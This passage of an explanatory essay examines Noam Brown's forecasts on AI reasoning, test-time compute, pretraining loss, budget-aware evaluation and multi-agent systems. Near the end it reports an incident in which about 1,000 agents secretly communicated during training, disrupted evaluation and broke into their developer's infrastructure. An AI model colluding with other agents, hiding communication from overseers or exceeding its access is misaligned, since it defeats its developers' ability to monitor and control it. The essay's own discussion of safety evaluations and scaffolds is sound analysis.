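He was more critical of how people read o3's results on ARC-AGI. The best score had risen from 32% with o1 to 88% with o3 in about three months, but nobody had published results for the two models at the same cost. The cheaper version of o3 used more than ten times as much compute as the cheapest o1, and the expensive version used more than a thousand times as much. The expensive version cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. OpenAI had also tuned this o3 for the benchmark. ARC Prize later raised its estimate for the cheaper version from $20 a task to $200, and Ord (2025) inferred that the expensive one had cost about $30,000 a task.

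Prices are falling, but Ord and Brown differ widely on how fast. Ord multiplied a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms by a 1.4-fold improvement in hardware to get a factor of about four a year. At that rate, a thousandfold saving takes five years. He based this figure on the history of training and acknowledged that inference might improve faster or slower. Brown's 2026 slides raise the possibility of a capability that costs $1 million today costing $100 next year, a 10,000-fold fall that would take more than six years at Ord's rate. The title of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* states the opposing view. A reader commenting on it suggested a sensible check, comparing how fast inference costs double with how fast the length of tasks that models can complete doubles.

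High cost matters less for some uses than for others. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* accepts that Ord is probably right about widespread use, but points out that a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. It leaves open whether such thresholds exist. Brown makes the same argument in his slides, asking what people would pay for new life-saving drugs or for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved. This is a good answer to the charge that test-time compute is too expensive to be worthwhile, but it doesn't make performance rise any faster with added compute.

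### The limits of reasoning training

A model must learn to use a long chain of thought before extra time helps it much, so the left half of the o1 chart also matters to Brown's claim. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the model he took to be its base. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy somewhat even when the chain of thought stayed the same length. The larger gain came from chains about 30 times longer, which the training had made useful. Ord found that accuracy on these longer chains rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens. This is some evidence for Brown's emphasis on length, but a developer who wants the full benefit pays about 30 times as much for every answer.

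Early reasoning training used very little compute by comparison. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, notes that o1 outperformed GPT-4o without a lot more training compute. Growth from such a small base can be very fast, but only for a while, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates how long. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, with ten times the reasoning training. OpenAI has not said how much that was, so Epoch AI used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with similar scores to o1, as a reference. R1's reasoning training took an estimated 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and cost about $1 million. The largest training runs of any kind took more than 10²⁶ operations, about 170 times as many. A developer starting from R1's level and increasing reasoning training tenfold every three to five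 months would close that gap within a year. After that, reasoning training could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year.

Epoch AI adds that developers might run out of suitable problems first, since reasoning training needs many varied, difficult problems. It also acknowledges that better data or algorithms might sustain progress after compute growth slows, and it thought o3 was very unlikely to be the limit.

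Ord is more pessimistic because performance rises more slowly with reinforcement learning than with test-time compute. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning took o1 only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times as much test-time compute. This was still good value while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training cost, since a tenfold increase might raise the total only from 1.01 times the cost of pretraining to 1.1 times. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase takes the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning had reached the cost of pretraining for its model Grok 4 in July 2025.

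In October 2025, Ord concluded that the easy gains from reinforcement learning were almost over and that test-time compute was the main thing left to scale. He considered this bad news because test-time compute gives a model more time without making it more intelligent. Both he and Brown assumed that pretraining alone could no longer sustain progress.

### What happened to pretraining

OpenAI published the data to test this in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released the company's record of how well its models predict text and argued that developers should compare models this way. Raschka (2026) explains the measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of those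 probabilities, so a lower loss means better prediction.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.91), or 40%, for the correct token, and 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

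*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, describes 13 models tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

The evidence from the period Brown was discussing supports him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's progress in those years must therefore have come almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. In the clearest comparison, from Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on overall capability and o3 scored 149.

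The comparison does not show how much of that gain came from longer thinking. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress from about the time reasoning models arrived, but notes that developers began using reasoning tokens, more inference compute and more reinforcement learning within the same few months. Its fourth measure, based on a programming benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

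Loss fell rapidly in 2026, which rules out the stronger view that pretraining had stopped producing gains. Brown's own complaint was about expense, and OpenAI's chart offers little evidence on that because it plots loss against dates. Raschka wanted to see loss plotted against training compute. Without that, outsiders cannot tell whether lower loss became cheaper to reach or OpenAI spent more.

The flat years may also have had more to do with OpenAI than with pretraining. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of delayed research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. If gw is right, Brown generalised from a problem at his own company, although the gains he expected from reasoning still arrived.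 According to Mowshowitz, Ord suspects that the bend comes from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the kind of progress Brown cares about. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce this loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad measures of capability show no matching bend in 2026. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. If that is right, prediction and the use of thinking time can improve at different rates, and a forecast of what a model can do must account for both.

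### Scores without budgets

By 2026 Brown thought it no longer made sense to give a model a single number on each benchmark, as he told François Chaubard in a conversation published by The Transcript Desk. A single number had been reasonable for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which could do little with extra compute, but a reasoning model's score depends on how much compute the tester lets it use.

Suppose one model scores 60% at $1 per question and gains 5 points with every tenfold increase in spending, while another scores 50% and gains 15. The first leads at $1, they tie at $10, and the second leads by 95% to 75% at $1,000. Someone with a hard problem and money to spend would do better with the second model, but a table of scores at $1 would rank it lower. Brown wants developers to plot performance against compute or time, and he credited ARC Prize with moving to such charts early. Ord had asked for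 much the same in January 2025. He also wanted the curves for old and new models to overlap in cost and appear beside curves for brute force and for people. He pointed to a METR chart of machine-learning research tasks that already did part of this, and which showed human experts gaining more from additional time than any of the models did.

The stakes are higher in safety evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon. In his slides, Brown calls these evaluations "broken". He writes that evaluators typically spend less than $100, but a determined state could easily spend $10 million, 100,000 times as much. A developer cannot prevent such spending by capping the cost of each query, because a user can write a scaffold, software that calls a model repeatedly and combines its answers.

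Brown proposes that evaluators project how a model would perform with far more test-time compute. They could measure its performance at $1, $10 and $100 and extend the curve. If it scored 4%, 8% and 12% on some dangerous task, a straight line adding 4 points for each tenfold increase in spending would reach 32% at $10 million. An error of 3 points in that slope would put the projection off by 15 points. The projection may also be too low, because performance plotted against the logarithm of compute tends to follow an S-shaped curve, and a model that fails almost every time at $100 is still on the shallow part before the curve steepens.

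Wall-clock time is also a problem. Brown acknowledges in his slides that if models come to work for months, the only way to be sure how one behaves after a month is to run it for a month. He does see one advantage in expensive tests. They show developers today what many people will be able to afford later, which gives developers time to prepare.

He also thinks inference capacity will become a strategic asset and model weights will matter relatively less, though securing them remains enormously important. Ord (2025) had reached a similar view about open weights in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, provided that developers use the additional compute to run models for customers and not mainly to train new ones.

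When the laboratories discussed shared safety limits in late 2026, they started from a different measure, pretraining loss. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and that no developer cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives the company's own loss curve and lists drawbacks of using loss. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, and Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning. Brown's point about budgets adds another difficulty, because a model has the same pretraining loss whether its user spends $100 or $10 million running it.

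## His forecasts and what happened to them

The forecast Brown says he got wrong is the one he gave Sutskever, that general reasoning would take a long time to work out. Over a meal in late 2021, when Brown was still working on games, Sutskever asked him when he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Brown said it was quite far away. He later told Latent Space he hadn't known that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on reinforcement learning and having some success.

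By October or November 2023, about two years after the meal, Brown considered the evidence conclusive that OpenAI had found the method. OpenAI released o1 less than a year later. Brown had not given Sutskever a specific number of years, so it is unclear how far off he was, and he told the story only in hindsight. His other claim, that pretraining alone would become unaffordable before it produced superintelligence, remains untested because developers added reasoning long before they reached that point.

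Some people who had seen the early results still doubted them. OpenAI had less computing power in 2023, and its researchers argued over how much to take from other projects for work on reasoning. One of them thought the company was overestimating the importance of reasoning and left for a competing lab. After OpenAI announced o1, that lab reorganised its research around reasoning, and the researcher told Brown that perhaps it was a big deal after all.

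### From seconds to weeks

In June 2025, Brown forecast that thinking times would grow to weeks, but he gave no dates. OpenAI's models were then thinking for about 15 minutes. His 2026 course slides list thinking times of seconds for o1, minutes for o3, hours for the model that took the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and days or weeks for scaffolds. By that list, thinking times had grown from minutes to days or weeks within about a year of his forecast.

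In June 2026, Brown said on No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* that, with a reasonably good scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could work for weeks on some benchmarks before its score levelled off. He also cited tests by the British government's AI Security Institute in which models were still improving after 100 million tokens.

Whether the last step counts depends on what "thinking" means, because o1 and o3 each wrote one chain of thought, whereas a scaffold strings many calls together. Brown had not tried a run of several weeks himself. He thought GPT-5.5, given the goal and left alone, could write a program to solve the last betting round of poker, but not a complete poker solver, which he described as basically his entire doctoral thesis. He said he wouldn't be surprised if a model could write the complete solver in one go within six months to a year. This is one of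 his few dated forecasts, and its range ends in June 2027.

### Competition problems and famous problems

About two months before the 2025 Olympiad, Brown was willing to bet that OpenAI's model would reach the gold-medal standard. A colleague put the chance at less than one in three but declined to bet against the team. Alex Wei, who led the work, told Sequoia Capital that he had thought gold in 2025 really unlikely when Brown asked him about it in his first week at the company.

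OpenAI gave the model the first day's problems at about one in the morning, after the contestants had finished. Like the contestants, it had four and a half hours for three problems. It produced five correct proofs over the two days, which was enough for gold. The core team was Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Brown, and the final push took about two months, though they relied on other groups' models and infrastructure. The team used parallel computation as well as long chains of thought. Brown and Wei had both worked on Cicero, which took years to build and could only play Diplomacy. This time they wanted methods that OpenAI could use elsewhere.

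The result left a large gap between competitions and research. About a year before the Olympiad, a Stanford mathematician had proposed working with Brown on hard problems, and Brown had answered that improving general reasoning was the most promising way to solve them. The mathematician sent Brown the same problem after every new reasoning model. The Olympiad model could not solve it either, but it recognised that it had failed.

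Brown measures this kind of progress by how long a problem takes someone good at mathematics. He explained the scale to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2026, according to 许's Chinese summary and translation of the interview, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员：除了自我进化，更可怕的是AI正学会“隐藏自己*. A problem from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, takes about five seconds. MATH problems take a minute, AIME problems ten minutes and Olympiad problems 100 minutes. Each year, models had moved on to problems that take about ten times as long, and Brown had expected that in about 2028 they would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million.

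In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids flow. Patel (2026) told his guest in *Noam Brown* that the company had run 10,000 AI agents, which used 130 billion tokens over 88 hours.

Brown's forecast was about two years too late, even though it was earlier than his own trend implied. Wei had told Sequoia Capital that a research breakthrough takes about 1,500 hours of work and a Millennium problem perhaps tens or hundreds of thousands. Starting from 100 minutes in mid-2025, a tenfold increase each year reaches 1,500 hours in mid-2028 and 100,000 hours only in 2030. Two weeks before the solution, Brown had bet against a researcher at a frontier laboratory who expected the first Millennium problem to remain unsolved until after 2027. Brown thought it would be solved sooner, but he too expected it to take longer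 than it did.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is another Millennium problem. Brown asked what people would pay for a proof of it or for a new drug to make a point about price. He did not predict when either would arrive. Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that was found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

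The proof shows that AI could help reach a result of this kind, but answering Brown's question would also require knowing how much computation the proof took and how much the mathematician contributed. In an account quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Guidance can replace a great deal of computation. Brown gave No Priors an example from earlier in 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, at a cost he called "dirt cheap". Other people then got the same disproof from GPT-5.5 by asking it to list possible approaches, picking a promising one and telling it to explore further. A scaffold could instead have made GPT-5.5 try every approach on its list, which Brown roughly estimated would cost between $1,000 and $100,000. Alpöge's guidance may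 have replaced a similar search by Claude, or a far larger one.

The price is easier to estimate for Navier–Stokes because OpenAI stated the number of tokens. At an illustrative $10 per million, 130 billion tokens would cost $1.3 million, more than the prize. The other half of Brown's question will take longer to settle because drug trials can only run so fast.

### Scaffolds and routers

"The ideal harness is no harness," Brown told Latent Space in June 2025. Before o1, developers had built elaborate harnesses, or scaffolds, that called GPT-4o many times to imitate reasoning. Reasoning models then did the same work from a single question, and the scaffolds often made them worse. Brown expected better models to make the next scaffolds unnecessary too, and advised developers not to spend six months on something they might have to throw away.

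Brown objected to building a special system so that a model would do well at one task, but not to tools. He thought a model playing chess could reasonably use a program to check whether a move was legal, but it should not make an illegal move and then take it back, since a robot that breaks something can't undo the damage. When other people began testing models on the video game Pokémon, he wanted OpenAI to run o3 without a harness, knowing that it wouldn't get very far.

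He expected the same fate for routers, which decide whether a question goes to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model. He said OpenAI wanted a single model that would need no router, but acknowledged that he could be wrong and that routers were useful for now. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a router between a fast model and a reasoning model, and said it planned to combine the two models. This doesn't refute Brown's forecast, because he had said only that routers would go away "eventually".

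By 2026 he was relying on scaffolds for some of his strongest evidence. In his slides, he credits them with the longest runs, and his example of GPT-5.5's hidden abilities on the Erdős problem needs one. But that example also supports his forecast, because the newer internal model found the disproof with little compute, while GPT-5.5 needed a compute-heavy scaffold or a helpful person. His poker tests also support it. GPT-5.2 needed his steering to write a solver for the last betting round, while GPT-5.5 needed almost none.

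Scaffolds do seem to become unnecessary for any given task as models improve. Developers then use new ones for harder tasks, so scaffolds as a whole have not disappeared. A developer who strictly followed Brown's advice would have avoided some wasted work but missed what the models of the time could do with scaffolds.

He was more measured about routers when he returned to No Priors. He accepted that a system combining several models' answers could beat each of them, but asked whether it would beat one model given the same total budget. If five models answer for $1 each, the fair comparison is with one model run for $5. He doubted that routing would do better in that comparison, and warned that a router tuned to a benchmark might bring little improvement in ordinary use.

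### Remote work

Latent Space also asked Brown what models would be able to do in a year. He expected them to do "a lot of remote work kind of tasks", including many outside software engineering. He didn't say how many tasks would count as a lot, or how well the models would do them.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a suitable test that October. It gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture and video animation, and measured how often evaluators judged the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 each succeeded on about 21%.

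Brown was right about the direction. Completing 41.3% of such projects is a lot by most standards, though even the best model failed on more than half. The year his forecast covered ended in June 2026, between the two measurements, and progress was so fast in that period that the figure for June could have been anywhere in a wide range.

The index scores finished pieces of work. It does not measure whether an agent could keep a job, which involves handling a client who changes the brief and remembering last week's mistakes. Brown had complained in 2025 that models lacked this kind of memory, comparing them to geniuses on their first day at work. A model would spend ten minutes on a task, then another ten on one that was nearly the same. The index also does not show how many employers use such agents. In June 2026 Brown said that models could not do everyone's job, no matter how much test-time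 compute they had.

### A civilization of agents

Brown's most ambitious forecast is that if billions of AI models could cooperate and compete over a long period, they would produce things far beyond what any model can do now. He notes that prehistoric people had the same bodies and brains as people today, yet could not build nuclear reactors or put anyone on the moon. He attributes the difference to billions of people cooperating, competing and building on each other's knowledge over thousands of years. He calls today's models the "cavemen of AI". In his slides, he adds that agents will persist, share knowledge and specialise as people do.

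The analogy has several weak points. People's knowledge grew because they tested ideas on crops, machines and diseases, and many of the bad ideas failed. Agents that only exchange text can build on a mistake as easily as on a discovery. Copies of one model also share much of their knowledge and many of their blind spots, so adding copies may not correct an error. Competition between agents raises the problem that Brown described for self-play, since someone has to decide what counts as winning.

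Memory may be the largest obstacle. Brown told No Priors that a model exists for a short context window (the amount of text it can consider at once) and then disappears. When a Latent Space host asked whether agents would save what they learned as reusable skills or developers would retrain models on it, Brown said he would be evasive until OpenAI had something to announce.

The Navier–Stokes run is the best-known test of agents working together on this scale. Brown told Patel that this approach is a way to scale test-time compute in parallel, but that it loses some efficiency because no agent has the whole context. It can still save a lot of time. Running 10,000 agents for 88 hours gives 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent.

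A single agent might not need nearly that long, though, because it would not duplicate other agents' work. OpenAI had published results for GPT-5.6 with one, four and 16 agents. 许 reports that on some benchmarks four agents took half as long as one and cost twice as much, and that 16 agents showed a similar pattern with slightly lower efficiency. If halving the time always took four times as many agents, 10,000 agents would be 100 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have needed about a year and 1.3 billion tokens to solve Navier–Stokes. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI had not tried the problem with one agent, and Brown said that careful tests with thousands would be too expensive.

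He also expected the benefit of using many agents to vary by task. Mathematics and web research divide up well, but 10,000 agents would probably be little help in writing a novel.

Brown gave the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes solution and attributed the rest to a very capable general model. OpenAI put more emphasis on the idea, making teams of agents a main product at its developer conference on 29 September, as 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*. Brown's estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it means that even he doesn't treat the result as proof of the civilization argument. Proof would require knowledge that outlasts a run and helps other agents with other problems.

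Agents can also cooperate in unwanted ways. In what 许 calls the Hugging Face incident, about 1,000 of OpenAI's agents found an unexpected way to communicate during training, although OpenAI was evaluating each one separately. Over three months they disrupted training and evaluation, and they eventually broke into some of OpenAI's infrastructure. Brown suspected that they had learned to cooperate in earlier training and carried the habit over. He blamed the models' goals rather than the use of many agents, and he still preferred to train agents to cooperate, since the alternative was to train them to deceive one another. He acknowledged that others at OpenAI disagreed.

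### Whether progress could explode overnight

Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that each improvement quickly leads to the next. Brown told No Priors in June 2026 that he did not expect this to happen overnight. Models do their best work in long runs, so the wall-clock limit applies to AI research too. He expected research to accelerate gradually and researchers' work to change as models took over parts of it.

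The parts of research that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI did two thirds of the work 100 times as fast and the remaining third took as long as before, research would take about 34% of the original time, making it roughly three times as fast. In September, Brown also used a threefold speedup as an example, telling Patel that it would already be enormous. He thought a speedup of 50% or tenfold was also possible, but doubted that research would become 100 times as fast overnight.

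AI models made the algorithms from Brown's doctorate run about 1,000 times as fast, but when he asked them for a better algorithm than anyone had published, they failed even with plenty of time. He called this a lack of research taste. In 2025 he had told Sequoia Capital that posing good new questions would be the next hurdle, and that he saw no fundamental barrier to models doing so. In 2026 he thought they were still bad at it but improving with each release, and might become useful quite suddenly.

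The argument from long thinking times is weaker than it first appears. By Brown's own estimate, the cost of a result like the Erdős disproof falls by a factor of 10 to 100 with each new model, and OpenAI was releasing one every two or three months. Running many agents in parallel can also shorten a run. By September he was putting more weight on experiments as a constraint. A mathematician can make progress by thought alone, but an AI researcher also has to train new models, which is harder to speed up. He also thought progress could be faster because AI would only need to become good at building better learners, and researchers can measure success at that fairly easily.

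Even if Brown is right that nothing will happen overnight, an intelligence explosion could still happen over months or years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance that such an explosion would make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.
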